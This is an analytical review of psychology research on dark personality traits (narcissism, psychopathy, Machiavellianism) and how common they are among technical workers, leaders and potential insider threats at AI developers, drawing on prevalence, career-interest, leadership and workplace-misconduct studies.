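Estimates of how many adults have narcissistic personality disorder range from about 1 to 6 per cent, and both ends come from the same American survey. In 2008, Frederick Stinson and colleagues reported about 6 per cent, counting people who had enough symptoms if at least one caused distress or difficulty in daily life. Two years later, Timothy Trull and colleagues reanalysed the same interviews, required every symptom to cause such problems, and got about 1 per cent. Narcissists with successful careers may report little distress, so the stricter rule tends to exclude those whom employers hire and promote.

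There is no comparable figure for Machiavellianism. Psychiatrists have never made it a diagnosis, so there is no accepted cutoff for counting someone as Machiavellian, and Sanz-García and colleagues list its prevalence as a question for future research. The gap matters because a patient schemer is perhaps the insider that an AI developer would find hardest to detect.

Among more than 37,000 people who answered questions about the Dark Factor online, over 16 per cent agreed or strongly agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant suffering along with them. By a stricter count, about 3 per cent gave answers that, taken together, would be worrying in somebody with real influence over a very powerful AI system, though where to draw the line is a matter of judgement.

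Agreeing with such a statement is very different from being disposed to act on it. The item about suffering doesn't specify whom the respondent has in mind, and someone thinking of a war criminal or an abusive former partner might agree without being a danger to any colleague. People who seek out a test of their own dark side are also not a random sample. The 16 per cent figure is decent evidence that vengeful feelings are common among ordinary people, but poor evidence of how many would sabotage an employer.

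### What careers do people with dark traits want?

If dark traits make technical work more attractive, applicants to an AI developer will differ from the general population even before the developer screens them. Several research teams have looked for this pattern by comparing people's traits with their career interests.

For *Dark vocational preferences*, Du, Templer and Rounds (2026) gave 609 undergraduates questionnaires on seven components of the dark triad and, two weeks later, one on career interests. Psychopathy had three components: boldness, meanness and disinhibition (lack of self-control). The researchers then used a network analysis to estimate how strongly each pair of variables was related, holding the others constant. The interest most strongly related to the dark traits was "influence", meaning leading and persuading people in business, politics and law.

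The study also linked psychopathic traits to mechanical and technical interests, but news reports disagree on which traits went with which interests. VICE's *The Careers That Attract the Most Psychopaths* reports that all three components of psychopathy went with interest in hands-on work. According to Mondal (2026), in *People with dark personality traits are naturally inclined towards leadership roles*, meanness went with interest in technology and hands-on work, disinhibition with hands-on and creative work, and boldness with health science. Both could be right if one reporter used the simple correlations and the other used the network analysis. The difference matters because mean people who like technology are a greater concern for an AI developer than impulsive people who like hands-on work. Neither report gives the size of the links, which could be very small, since a simple correlation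 of .08 is statistically significant in a sample of 609.

Earlier work found similar patterns. In *Niche-specialization at work*, Jonason, Wee and colleagues studied samples of 424 and 274 people and found that those high in psychopathy were more interested in practical careers, while those high in Machiavellianism wanted to avoid caring for others. In PsyPost's *Grandiose narcissists prefer careers in science and business*, the psychologist Julie Aitken Schermer describes a positive link between psychopathy and interest in mathematics, physics and engineering. She says Machiavellians have no clear interests but do not want to help people.

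The largest study found no link with technical interests worth speaking of. de Hesselle, Einsiedler and colleagues (2026), in *Aversive Personality and RIASEC Dimensions*, used six samples from Germany, the United States and Denmark, 8,409 people in all. The team, which included the three psychologists who proposed the Dark Factor (D), compared D with a standard scheme that sorts careers into six types:

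- realistic (practical or manual work)
- investigative (research and analysis)
- artistic
- social (teaching, nursing, therapy)
- enterprising (managing and selling)
- conventional (orderly work with rules and records)

People high in D were clearly less interested in social careers (correlations from −.50 to −.21) and somewhat less interested in artistic ones (−.31 to −.12). The correlations for social careers mean that, of 100 people in the top half for D, between 33 and 43 would be in the top half for interest in such careers, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. D had no consistent, substantial relation to realistic, investigative or conventional interests. Programming and scientific research are mostly investigative and partly conventional, so people high in D don't seem to prefer the kind of work AI developers offer. This is the most direct evidence on that question.

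Part of the University of Copenhagen's *Dark personality levels relate to people's job interests and chosen careers* (2026) uses Danish registers to examine the jobs people actually held, rather than students' stated interests, which may not lead to a career. In the Danish data, D had a small positive correlation with practical, craft-oriented jobs. The researchers had not expected this and did not find it in the German or American data, and Lea de Hesselle advises against drawing strong conclusions.

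The D results and the psychopathy results are compatible. Psychopathy includes features that D leaves out, such as impulsiveness and a taste for risk, and these may be what draws people to machinery and tools. If so, a manipulative person without those features would be no more likely than anyone else to become an engineer. People with strong dark traits who avoid teaching and nursing also have to work somewhere else, which will slightly raise the average level of these traits in every other occupation, technical or not.

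### Students of science and engineering

Most comparisons between degree subjects are about business students, who tend to score higher on these traits than psychology students. Anna Vedel and Dorthe Thomsen's 2017 Danish study tested students just starting degrees in psychology, politics, business and law. The business students already scored higher on psychopathy than the psychology students, so their courses cannot have caused the difference. The study did not include any technical subjects.

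*Un(desirable) traits?* (Holubova, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys of students recruited through social media in several Western countries. In the first, 63 of the 400 participants studied natural sciences or engineering. These students scored higher on the Short Dark Triad questionnaire than students of arts, humanities and social sciences, and about the same as those in business, law and economics. Field of study explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores, and gender about 5 per cent.

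Splitting the students by gender makes the technical result look less solid.

| Field of study | Men's average dark triad score (1 to 5) | Women's average dark triad score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences and engineering | 2.85 | 2.72 |
| Business, law and economics | 3.01 | 2.74 |
| Arts, humanities and social sciences | 2.88 | 2.54 |

Male scientists and engineers scored marginally lower than men in the arts and social sciences, so the overall difference between the two fields comes entirely from the women and from the different proportions of men in each field. Since men make up most of the workforce in question, this difference is of limited use for predicting how an AI developer's staff would score.

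The second survey, of 213 students, added a measure of sadism. This time only business, law and economics students scored significantly higher than arts and social science students. The survey included only 28 science and engineering students, so it could have detected only a large difference for them. Only 41 of the 213 students were men. Holubova and colleagues describe the second survey as a replication of the first, but it replicated only the finding for business students, not the one for technical students.

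Less reassuringly, the science and engineering students in the second survey had the highest average for risk-taking, and they scored significantly higher than the arts and social science students on both risk-taking and amoralism. The amoralism scale measures brutality, distrust and contempt for rules. The risk-taking scale covers camping in the wilderness as well as affairs and betting, so a high score isn't necessarily a bad sign. The amoralism result would matter more if it held up in a larger sample.

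Neither survey found a reliable difference in dark traits between undergraduates and postgraduates. This is weak evidence that further study neither drives out students with these traits nor strengthens the traits in those who stay. Following the same people over time would be a better test.

### People who work in IT

In *Where a psychopathic personality matters at work*, Stephan and colleagues (2023) gave the Short Dark Triad to 2,109 people working in Germany and compared nine industries, including IT, which had 123 participants. Their sample is closer to the staff of a technology company than the samples in any of the student surveys.

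| Trait (scored 1 to 5) | IT | Education and research | Highest-scoring industry | Whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 2.90 | 2.67 | 2.91 (automotive and engineering) | 2.81 |
| Psychopathy | 2.07 | 1.98 | 2.24 (architecture and construction) | 2.10 |
| Machiavellianism | 3.00 | 3.02 | 3.10 (retail) | 3.04 |

IT workers were average on psychopathy and Machiavellianism and slightly above average on narcissism. Industry explained only 1.4 per cent of the differences between people in narcissism, 1.3 per cent in psychopathy and 0.4 per cent in Machiavellianism, so it barely predicts a person's traits. Average psychopathy scores were well below the midpoint of the scale in every industry, but average Machiavellianism scores were close to it, so mild cynicism about other people appears to be normal at work.

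If the cutoff is two standard deviations above the average of the whole sample, as it was for intelligence, about 2.0 per cent of IT workers would score above it for psychopathy, 2.0 per cent for Machiavellianism and 3.3 per cent for narcissism, compared with 2.3 per cent of the whole sample for each trait. These estimates assume that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each industry. The psychopathy average for IT workers comes from only 123 people, so the margin of error for their share runs from about 1.3 to 3.0 per cent.

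The makeup of this group is a bigger worry. All of them were studying as well as working, their average age was 28, and 72 per cent of the full sample were women. "IT" is also an industry, not an occupation, so it includes recruiters and salespeople at software firms. An AI researcher might have ticked either "IT" or "education and research", which are about 0.4 standard deviations apart on narcissism, near opposite ends of the range for all industries. Academic science and commercial software may well attract different people, and AI developers hire from both.

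The best-known list of the most psychopathic professions is probably Kevin Dutton's, from an online survey of 5,400 people. According to Sanz-García and colleagues, his top ten in Britain includes chief executives, lawyers, surgeons, priests and civil servants, while nurses, therapists and accountants are in the bottom ten. Neither list includes engineers or programmers. They may be in the middle, which would fit the German results.

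### The share of men

Men score higher than women on most measures of dark traits. In Holubova's first survey, the gap was about two-thirds of a standard deviation, much larger than any gap between fields of study. A field with more men will therefore tend to have a higher average score, even if men and women each score the same there as in other fields.

If 7.9 per cent of men and 2.9 per cent of women are psychopaths, psychopaths would make up 5.4 per cent of a workforce that is half male and 6.9 per cent of one that is 80 per cent male. The difference in the share of men alone would raise prevalence by more than a quarter. With the stricter two-standard-deviation cutoff, the same proportional increase would raise prevalence from 2.3 to about 2.9 per cent. The estimates for men and women are imprecise because they come from only six studies.

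Whether to adjust for sex depends on the question. A test of whether engineering attracts callous people should compare male engineers with other men, and the evidence that it does is then quite weak. An estimate of how many psychopathic people an AI developer employs should not adjust for sex, because if most of the employees are men, the rate for men is the one that mostly applies.

Correcting for gender can also hide part of a real link between the trait and the career. This would happen if men choose practical work partly because they are, on average, less interested in caring for others. Holubova and colleagues also did not check whether the questionnaires work the same way for both sexes, and men may score higher simply because they find it easier to agree that they like revenge.

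In the German study, Stephan and colleagues tested whether gender explained the differences between industries and concluded that it played a part for narcissism but none for psychopathy. However, their model treats industry as an outcome that goes up or down, when it is a category with no natural order, so the result is hard to interpret. Separate average scores for men and women within IT would have been more informative.

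### From ordinary technical workers to AI developers

Most students who are interested in technology never become engineers, and most engineers would not get through a leading AI developer's hiring process. Studies of students' interests can show whether people drawn to technical careers have unusual levels of dark traits, but not whether those traits help or hurt them in competing for the few best jobs, or affect who leaves after being hired.

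Leading AI developers also offer more influence, pay and prestige than ordinary technical employers. Of the interests Du and colleagues studied, influence over other people was the most closely tied to dark traits, and a job building the most capable AI systems offers far more of it than a job maintaining a payroll database. People with dark traits might therefore apply to an AI developer even if they have no special love of computers, and surveys of IT workers would miss them. On the other hand, some staff join because they worry about what AI could do to others, and callous people don't typically have that concern. It is unclear which effect is larger.

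There is some reason to doubt that either effect is enormous. According to *Personality Profiles of 263 Occupations*, occupation accounts for 2 to 7 per cent of the differences between people on five broad personality dimensions, after controlling for age and gender. One of these, agreeableness, is low in people with any of the dark triad traits. If occupation also explained 7 per cent of the differences in psychopathy, the average for a typical occupation would be about a quarter of a standard deviation above or below the general average. In occupations within that range, about 0.9 to 3.6 per cent of members would be above the two-standard-deviation cutoff. About a third of occupations would fall outside the range if occupational averages follow a bell curve. A single employer can also be more unusual than an occupation, since it selects people within one.

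The estimate for IT workers, about 2 per cent, is at the top of the 1 to 2 per cent range suggested by the research on intelligence. Applying both adjustments would partly count any effect of intelligence twice, because IT workers are brighter than average and their scores partly include that effect. The two figures are better treated as separate, rough estimates of the same number. An AI developer with an unusual culture or an unusually male workforce could be at 3 or 4 per cent without contradicting these studies, and one that attracts conscientious people could be below 1 per cent.

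## Do these traits help people reach leadership positions?

Dark traits seem to help people become leaders, but only a little. The link is clearest for narcissism and, among men, for psychopathy. It is weak enough that most people with strong dark traits never become leaders, and most leaders have ordinary scores. But even a weak link matters when few people reach the top. On plausible figures, people with very high scores on a given trait make up about 2 per cent of the population and 3 to 6 per cent of senior leaders.

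An AI developer has more reason to worry about leaders than about other staff, because leaders control decisions as well as systems. A trait can help at one stage of a career and hurt at another. People have to want power, get it and then keep it, and keeping it may or may not depend on using it well. Researchers have mostly studied how people get power. They call this leadership emergence, which means becoming a leader or being seen as one, and they distinguish it from leadership effectiveness, which is how well someone leads.

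### Wanting to lead

People with dark traits tend to be keener than others to lead. Kennedy, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad*, surveyed 750 students at a university in Singapore. Plans to become a leader or manager correlated at .19 with the dark triad as a whole and .17 with Machiavellianism. Gender was related to both the traits and the plans, but controlling for it lowers the .19 correlation only to about .15.

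Students high in Machiavellianism were more likely to enjoy leading (r = .27) and less willing to lead when they had nothing to gain from it (r = −.26). For narcissism, Kennedy and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that found a correlation of .51 with enjoying leadership. No dark trait correlates nearly as strongly with becoming a leader, which suggests that much of the extra ambition doesn't result in a leadership position.

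Politicians may show the same pattern. Maier and colleagues (2022) gave candidates for German state parliaments a six-statement measure of the Dark Factor (D). On a 1-to-5 scale, the candidates averaged 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students in a separate study. The gap is large, and it is surprising because politicians have good reason to present themselves favorably. But students differ from candidates in many ways besides ambition, and the two studies may not have used the same statements. Many candidates also lose, so the result is better evidence about who seeks office than about who wins it.

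### Becoming a leader

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) pooled 92 samples and found a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. The correlation held for men but was close to zero for women. The result for men is more relevant to technical staff.

According to Kennedy and colleagues, the meta-analysis's positive link between psychopathy and leadership emergence holds when emergence is measured by rank, speed of promotion and the number of leadership posts held. When peers rated one another's leadership potential, the correlation was slightly negative and not statistically significant. Psychopathic people may therefore rise without their colleagues regarding them as leaders, presumably because bosses decide most promotions.

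*Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* reports a survey of 3,387 people in which those who scored higher on psychopathy said they had held slightly more leadership positions (r = .13). The correlation was .15 for fearless dominance (boldness and social confidence), .09 for self-centred impulsivity and .05 for coldheartedness. But people who scored higher on psychopathy also reported less education (r = −.23) and very slightly lower incomes (r = −.06). Some of the link with leadership could come from boasting, and some could arise because men score higher on psychopathy and hold more leadership posts.

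*Implications of Psychopathy for the Workplace* (Smith, 2013) similarly found that, among 312 adults, boldness was associated with leadership activities but meanness and disinhibition were not.

Boldness is not harmful by itself. *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?* reports that subordinates who saw their managers as bold tended to find them less abusive, while those who saw them as mean or disinhibited tended to find them more abusive. Promotion therefore seems to favour boldness, the part of psychopathy that an AI developer has least reason to fear, though callous people who are also bold will still benefit.

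The evidence is more precise for narcissism. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) pooled 18 samples with 3,131 people and found that narcissism had a correlation of .12 with leadership emergence, or .16 after correcting for measurement error. Twelve of the samples were of undergraduates, whom researchers typically put in a leaderless group discussion to record who came to be seen as the leader. The corrected correlation for working adults was .12.

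Extraversion can account for the entire link between narcissism and leader emergence. It correlates at .55 with narcissism and .33 with emergence, so extraversion alone would produce a correlation of about .55 × .33 = .18 between the two, slightly more than the .16 observed. However, in two of the three studies in *Leader emergence*, Brunell and colleagues (2008) found that the power component of narcissism predicted who emerged as leader even after they controlled for extraversion and the other broad personality traits. A company that promotes outgoing people will still promote more narcissists, whether or not it values narcissism itself.

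The evidence is thinnest for Machiavellianism. In a 2016 study of 793 German employees early in their careers, Daniel Spurk, Anita Keller and Andreas Hirschi found that those higher in Machiavellianism were more likely to hold a leadership position, those higher in narcissism earned more, and those higher in psychopathy did worse on every measure of success. The psychopathy result conflicts with the meta-analysis, possibly because the researchers held the other two traits constant, which would remove much of the boldness that psychopathy shares with narcissism.

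*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 245 samples and found that people higher in Machiavellianism or psychopathy consistently performed worse at their jobs. If Machiavellians get ahead, it is probably not because they work better.

### Are many chief executives psychopaths?

Marcus Credé, one of the three researchers behind the psychopathy meta-analysis, says there is "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite, despite the claim, in a headline quoted by Iowa State University, that one in five chief executives is a psychopath. The British Psychological Society suggests that the clearest support for the idea that psychopathy is more common in business comes from *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010). That study also supplied one of the three samples behind the 12.9 per cent estimate for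 organisations.

Paul Babiak was a consultant to seven US companies that had picked 203 people for management development programmes, which train staff considered worth investing in. Of these, 158 were managers, including 21 chief executives, presidents or division presidents. The other 45 managed nobody but seemed to have potential.

Babiak scored each person on Hare's checklist, using interviews, his observations, conversations with colleagues, and company records. He left out two items about criminal history and scaled up the scores from the other 18. Four-fifths of the participants scored between 0 and 3 out of 40. Eight participants, or 3.9 per cent, reached the usual cutoff of 30.

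To compare these people with the general population, Babiak and colleagues converted the scores to the scale of a shorter version of the checklist. About 3 per cent of the corporate sample reached the equivalent cutoff, compared with 0.2 per cent of a community sample. The average corporate score was slightly lower than the community average, so the higher rate came from a small group of very high scorers.

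The companies also supplied ratings of most participants by their bosses and colleagues.

| What bosses or colleagues rated | Correlation with psychopathy score |
|---|---|
| Communication skills | .33 |
| Strategic thinking | .30 |
| Creativity and innovation | .27 |
| Leadership skills | .04 (not significant) |
| Performance appraisal | −.41 |
| Management style | −.49 |
| Being a team player | −.71 |

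People who scored high on psychopathy impressed others as speakers and thinkers, but coworkers found them hard to work with and bosses thought they performed badly. Babiak and colleagues conclude that psychopathy has more to do with how people come across than with how well they do their jobs.

The study can't support the claim about chief executives. Eight people out of 203 is about 4 per cent, with a margin of error from about 2 to 8 per cent, which is far below one in five. The sample included at most 21 chief executives. Babiak and colleagues list vice-presidents, directors and lower managers among the nine highest scorers, but no chief executive or president.

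Psychopathy scores were also unrelated to rank (r = .02) and to whether the company considered someone high-potential. The British Psychological Society was therefore wrong to say that high scorers in this sample tended to hold higher positions, although a study of this size could miss a true correlation of about .15.

The participants were not a random sample of executives or managers. Babiak alone scored the participants for psychopathy, and he had talked to their supervisors, peers and subordinates. A manager's bad reputation could have both raised his psychopathy score and lowered his colleagues' ratings of him, which would make correlations such as −.71 too strong.

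The gap between 0.2 and 3 per cent is also too large for promotion alone to explain. If psychopathy follows a bell curve and these 203 people were the top 1 per cent of the workforce, which is a generous assumption, psychopathy would have to correlate at more than .4 with whatever gets people promoted to produce that gap. No study has found a correlation close to that. Much of the difference probably comes from how Babiak chose or scored his participants.

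Later writers have dropped most of these qualifications. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?* (Hafeez and Qadeer, 2026) gives the share of "corporate psychopaths" as 5.9 per cent, against 1.2 per cent in the community. In the original study, those figures are for people who met a looser cutoff for "possible" psychopathy.

### From a weak correlation to a share of leaders

The correlations give a better estimate of how many leaders score high. Suppose that a dark trait and whatever wins promotion both follow a bell curve, and that only the top 1 per cent reach senior posts. Those people average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in whatever wins promotion. If it correlates with the trait at .07, they average .07 × 2.67 = 0.19 standard deviations above the mean on the trait. Then 3.5 per cent of them score at least two standard deviations above the mean on the trait, compared with 2.3 per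 cent of the whole population.

Landay and colleagues call the link for psychopathy weak. The table uses a correlation of .07 to illustrate a weak link, and also shows results for the correlations reported above.

| Correlation | What it represents | Share above the cutoff in the top 10% | Share above the cutoff in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No link at all | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| .05 | Coldheartedness and number of leadership posts | 2.8% | 3.1% |
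| .07 | Illustrative weak link | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| .13 | Psychopathy and number of leadership posts | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| .16 | Narcissism and leadership emergence (Grijalva and colleagues) | 4.1% | 5.6% |

So a correlation of .07 makes high scorers about one and a half times as common at the top, and .16 about two and a half times. Stricter selection raises their share only slightly. With a correlation of .07, they would still make up just under 4 per cent of the top 0.1 per cent.

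The correlation would have to be about .47 for one in five of the top 1 per cent to be above the cutoff. By comparison, *Personality and leadership* (2002), a meta-analysis of 73 samples, reports that extraversion is the most consistent predictor of leadership among the five broad personality traits, with a correlation of only .31.

These shares could be too high because the calculation assumes that each increase in the trait helps as much as the last. Landay and colleagues found small curved relationships between the trait and every measure of leadership. Karen Landay and Peter Harms, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, suggest that some psychopathic boldness may make a leader more effective while too much does harm. If promotion works the same way, people with extreme scores gain less than the table implies.

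### Repeated promotion and founding a company

Senior leaders have usually won several promotions. A small advantage at each one could compound, depending on how companies decide whom to promote.

If three promotions each go to slightly more than the top fifth of candidates, 1 per cent of those who start get through all three. If the same fixed qualities decide every round, the winners are the top 1 per cent, and a correlation of .07 again gives a share of 3.5 per cent. If each round is instead decided afresh on new evidence, with the same slight advantage from the trait, the share reaches about 4.2 per cent. Most real careers are probably in between. However, correlations with rank or with the number of posts held already reflect whole careers, so compounding them across promotions would count the advantage twice.

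Founders skip internal promotion, but they still have to win over investors and early employees, who often decide after a few meetings. First impressions favour narcissists. Grijalva and colleagues found a corrected correlation between narcissism and leadership emergence of .18 when raters had known the person for less than a week, and .09 when they had known the person for longer. The margins of error overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Wanting to lead also matters more when people can appoint themselves, and narcissism is linked much more strongly to wanting to lead than to being promoted.

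If narcissism correlated at .30 with the qualities that lead someone to found a successful company, about 10 per cent of people in the top 1 per cent on those qualities would be above the cutoff. That is a guess at the upper end, because a company also has to survive, which takes more than ambition. The figure would also overstate the number of founders willing to harm others, because narcissism only partly overlaps with D.

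There is little direct evidence on founders, and none of it seems to cover the founders of AI developers. Hafeez and Qadeer's November 2026 review covers 107 studies of dark traits at work, with 51,124 respondents. But they searched for phrases such as "benefits of Dark Triad" and included only studies that reported a positive outcome. Their review is good evidence that dark traits sometimes help people, but we can't use it to estimate how often.

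### Using power and keeping it

On average, people with dark traits make no better leaders than anyone else, and those high in psychopathy are probably slightly worse. Landay and colleagues found that psychopathic tendencies had a weak negative correlation with leadership effectiveness and a moderate negative correlation with transformational leadership, which means inspiring followers and helping them develop.

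Psychopathic tendencies were also associated with slightly higher effectiveness in men and lower effectiveness in women. Landay and Harms interpret this as a double standard, in which people reward men for behaviour they punish in women. Effectiveness in these studies mostly means ratings by supervisors, peers, subordinates or the leaders themselves, so it partly measures approval.

Grijalva and colleagues found that narcissism had a correlation of .03 with leadership effectiveness when other people rated the leaders, and .29 when leaders rated themselves. They also found signs that moderately narcissistic leaders were more effective than those with low or high narcissism.

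Some researchers believe that psychopathy can help certain leaders, and Vergauwe, Hofmans and colleagues (2021), in *Psychopathy and leadership effectiveness*, tested three explanations of such "successful psychopathy":

- **Severity.** A moderate amount helps, while a large amount hurts.
- **Moderated expression.** Some other quality, such as intelligence or a good upbringing, steers psychopathic people towards acceptable behaviour.
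- **Configuration.** Some components of psychopathy help and others hurt.

The researchers compared leaders' descriptions of themselves with their subordinates' ratings in two samples, of 178 and 668 pairs. Only the configuration explanation had consistent support. This result casts some doubt on the curves in the two meta-analyses and fits the finding that boldness and coldness have different links to leadership.

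*Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues, 2012) found that historians rated bolder presidents more highly. All 42 people in the sample had become president, so the result can't show whether boldness helped them get there.

How much power a leader holds may also matter. PsyPost's *Teams led by powerful but psychopathic leaders perform worse, study finds* (2023) describes Kranefeld's study of German middle managers, in which meanness was associated with poor team performance when the manager also had a lot of formal power. If that holds at higher levels, a mean person might do little damage in a junior post and so look like a safe choice for a senior one.

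Very few researchers have directly studied whether people with these traits lose their positions when they lead badly. Grijalva and colleagues point to work by the Center for Creative Leadership, an American research and training organisation, on why managers' careers fail. Its ten main reasons include insensitivity, arrogance, betraying trust and excessive ambition, which all sound a lot like narcissism. This is some evidence that narcissists lose power more often than others, although the Center's researchers did not measure narcissism itself.

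A few cases from Babiak's companies point the other way. Two participants lost their jobs for poor performance during the study, and neither had a high psychopathy score. Two high scorers went on probation, one for conflict with his boss and the other for poor technical work. Both still had their jobs when they began legal action against their employers. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, but a company might well hesitate to dismiss someone who is likely to sue.

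### Do colleagues notice and block such people?

Colleagues often spot a manipulator, and one might expect them to keep him from rising. Grijalva and colleagues describe an experiment by Delroy Paulhus in which people met for group discussions over several weeks. Participants found the narcissists among them confident and entertaining at first, but hostile and arrogant by the end. Landay and Harms report that employees of leaders with psychopathic tendencies "really, really disliked them".

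Dislike doesn't necessarily stop a career, though. *Personality and leadership* reports a correlation of only .08 between agreeableness and leadership, so being unpleasant is barely a handicap. The companies Babiak studied chose high scorers for development programmes despite having bad appraisals and complaints from colleagues on file. Babiak and colleagues think that once senior people have decided someone is a future leader, poor reviews rarely change their minds. According to Iowa State University's account of the meta-analysis, people who suffer under an abusive boss often find another job instead of reporting the abuse. Landay and Harms conclude that organisations are failing altogether to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies.

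Mindwise's *The Mask of Sanity* reports that leaders with psychopathic traits can influence subordinates' perceptions by displaying emotions they do not feel. If colleagues block only clumsy manipulators from promotion, the manipulators who reach the top will be those who hide it best. Studies that rely on colleagues' ratings would tend to miss them too.

AI developers could be better or worse than average at noticing these traits before promoting someone. Engineers who share code and review one another's work for years learn how their colleagues treat people. But a company that doubles its staff in a year has to promote some people whom few colleagues know well.

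### Unstable and competitive settings

Dark traits may be an advantage only in unstable or highly competitive settings. Nai and Maier (2023) suggest that narcissism helps politicians most in turbulent times, and that psychopathy helps in socially competitive environments. Colgan (2013) argues that revolutions favour ambitious, ruthless leaders who tolerate risk. If they are right, averages across ordinary workplaces overstate the advantage in a stable organisation and understate it in an unstable one.

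This argument is not very reassuring for AI developers, because they compete fiercely in a field that changes from month to month. Babiak and colleagues raised a related worry in 2010. They noted that companies were starting to drop formal performance reviews because the companies believed these held back innovation, and wondered how psychopathic managers would fare with fewer checks.

But the evidence that these traits help people rise more in turbulent conditions is weak. Much of it comes from politics, where voters choose between candidates they barely know. A direct test would measure the traits of new employees at stable and fast-growing companies and follow them to see who rises. Without such a test, 3 or 4 per cent is a better central guess for the rate of psychopathy among the leaders of an AI developer, though the 5 or 6 per cent at the bottom of the table is a reasonable possibility.

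## Do people with these traits do more harm as insiders?

People with dark traits are probably more likely than others to harm an organisation that trusts them, but the evidence is weaker for more serious harm. Psychologists have linked the traits to petty misconduct in many thousands of employees. The evidence on sabotage comes mainly from surveys about imaginary situations, and the evidence on espionage comes almost entirely from the files of people who got caught. Serious insider crime is so rare that almost no high scorers will commit it, even if their risk is several times the average.

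### Ordinary misconduct at work

Psychologists call deliberate acts that harm an employer or colleagues "counterproductive work behaviour". The term covers everything from long lunch breaks to theft and sabotage. *Normal and Derailing Personality Predictors of Counterproductive Work Behaviors* (Boudreaux, Muller and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that as many as 90 per cent of employees admit to some of it.

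*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad* (O'Boyle and colleagues, 2012) found that workplace misconduct correlated at .43 with narcissism, .25 with Machiavellianism and .07 with psychopathy, after correcting for measurement error. At those correlations, about 64 of every 100 people in the top half for narcissism would also be in the top half for misconduct. The figure would be about 58 for Machiavellianism and 52 for psychopathy, compared with 50 if there were no link.

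Psychopathy is the trait most closely associated with crime, yet it predicts misconduct surprisingly weakly. One likely reason is that many of the psychopathy samples consisted of police officers, soldiers and prison guards, and O'Boyle and colleagues found a weaker link in jobs that carry authority. The most common measure was also a scale from an old clinical test that many American police forces use in hiring. Applicants have a strong incentive to give reassuring answers, and those who don't may never become police officers.

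More recent research finds a stronger link. Roth and Klehe (2025), in *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, pooled 166 samples with 49,350 people and concluded that psychopathy substantially increases misconduct. Some other recent estimates reach .48 for psychopathy and .46 for Machiavellianism. Sui (2026) found that psychopathy was also the trait most strongly linked to bullying colleagues, though results varied greatly between studies. *Narcissism and Counterproductive Work Behavior (CWB)* reports that the high figure for narcissism came from only nine samples with 2,708 people. All three traits are linked to misconduct, but which matters most is not settled.

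O'Boyle and colleagues also report that the three traits together explain 28 per cent of the variation in misconduct between people. That figure is probably too high, because their model gives psychopathy a negative weight, meaning that it predicts less misconduct when the other two traits are held constant. They think this is most likely a statistical quirk, which can arise when a weak predictor overlaps heavily with stronger ones. Based on their correlations, narcissism and Machiavellianism alone would explain about 20 per cent.

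Roth and Klehe distinguished primary psychopathy, roughly the cold, calculating Factor 1, from secondary psychopathy, roughly the impulsive Factor 2. The links with bad behaviour were mostly stronger for secondary psychopathy. Hedrih (2026) notes in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* that these are only associations, and that the data can't show what produces them.

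AI developers hire few very impulsive people, so the psychopathic people they do hire probably cause less day-to-day trouble than one would expect from the overall figures. That doesn't make them less dangerous, because a calculating person has little reason to steal stationery or shout at a colleague, and good reason to avoid attention until there is something worth taking.

Many of these studies ask the same people about their personality and their misconduct in a single survey. People who are frank about one tend to be frank about the other, which inflates the correlation, while manipulators who conceal both weaken it. Anonymous surveys are still valuable because they can pick up misconduct that employers didn't notice.

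Being careless or quarrelsome predicts misconduct about as well as being narcissistic does. Boudreaux and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which misconduct correlated at −.37 with conscientiousness and −.36 with agreeableness. But another meta-analysis they cite found that the dark triad improved predictions even after taking the five broad personality traits into account.

Their own survey of 704 American workers measured 11 kinds of misconduct separately. Three of the four researchers work for the company whose personality tests they used. Attention-seeking and impulsive risk-taking were among the best predictors of overt misconduct, while absenteeism and poor work were linked more to low self-discipline, low ambition and poor emotional stability. People with high overall misconduct scores can therefore be very different from one another, and few of them are potential saboteurs.

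### From misconduct to sabotage

The security researcher Michele Maasberg and her colleagues proposed a model in 2015 that applies the dark triad to malicious insiders. In the model, these traits lead to an attack only when combined with an opportunity and some kind of crisis. For example, a Machiavellian engineer with access to valuable files may do nothing for years because he has no reason to use them, then take them when the company refuses him a promotion or he runs into debt. A colleague with the same access and the same problem, but without the trait, would only complain.

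In this model, Machiavellians act when they expect to gain, narcissists because they don't think about anyone else, and psychopaths for the thrill, whatever the risk. If the model is right, the threat of punishment should deter a Machiavellian much more than a psychopath.

Maasberg and her colleagues based the model on existing theory and on reports of known cases, whose investigators often described the culprits as entitled, arrogant or lacking in conscience. They later tested part of it on 768 working adults recruited online. Participants read about an employee who has just been refused a raise and finds a restricted salary database left open. The employee sees that several colleagues earn 20 per cent more, copies the database and posts it on the company's website. Participants then imagined themselves in the employee's place and answered questions about their intentions.

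All three traits predicted an intention to do the same. On a scale where 0 means no link, the figures were .56 for psychopathy, .38 for Machiavellianism and .29 for narcissism. O'Boyle and colleagues found the reverse order for ordinary misconduct.

These links are strong, but participants faced no consequences for saying they would leak an imaginary database. The researchers adapted their measure of intention from a revenge scale, and questionnaires for dark traits often include statements about revenge too, so the link may be partly circular. The study also can't test the most interesting part of the model, which is whether traits matter more when people have an opportunity and a grievance, because the story gave every participant the same ones.

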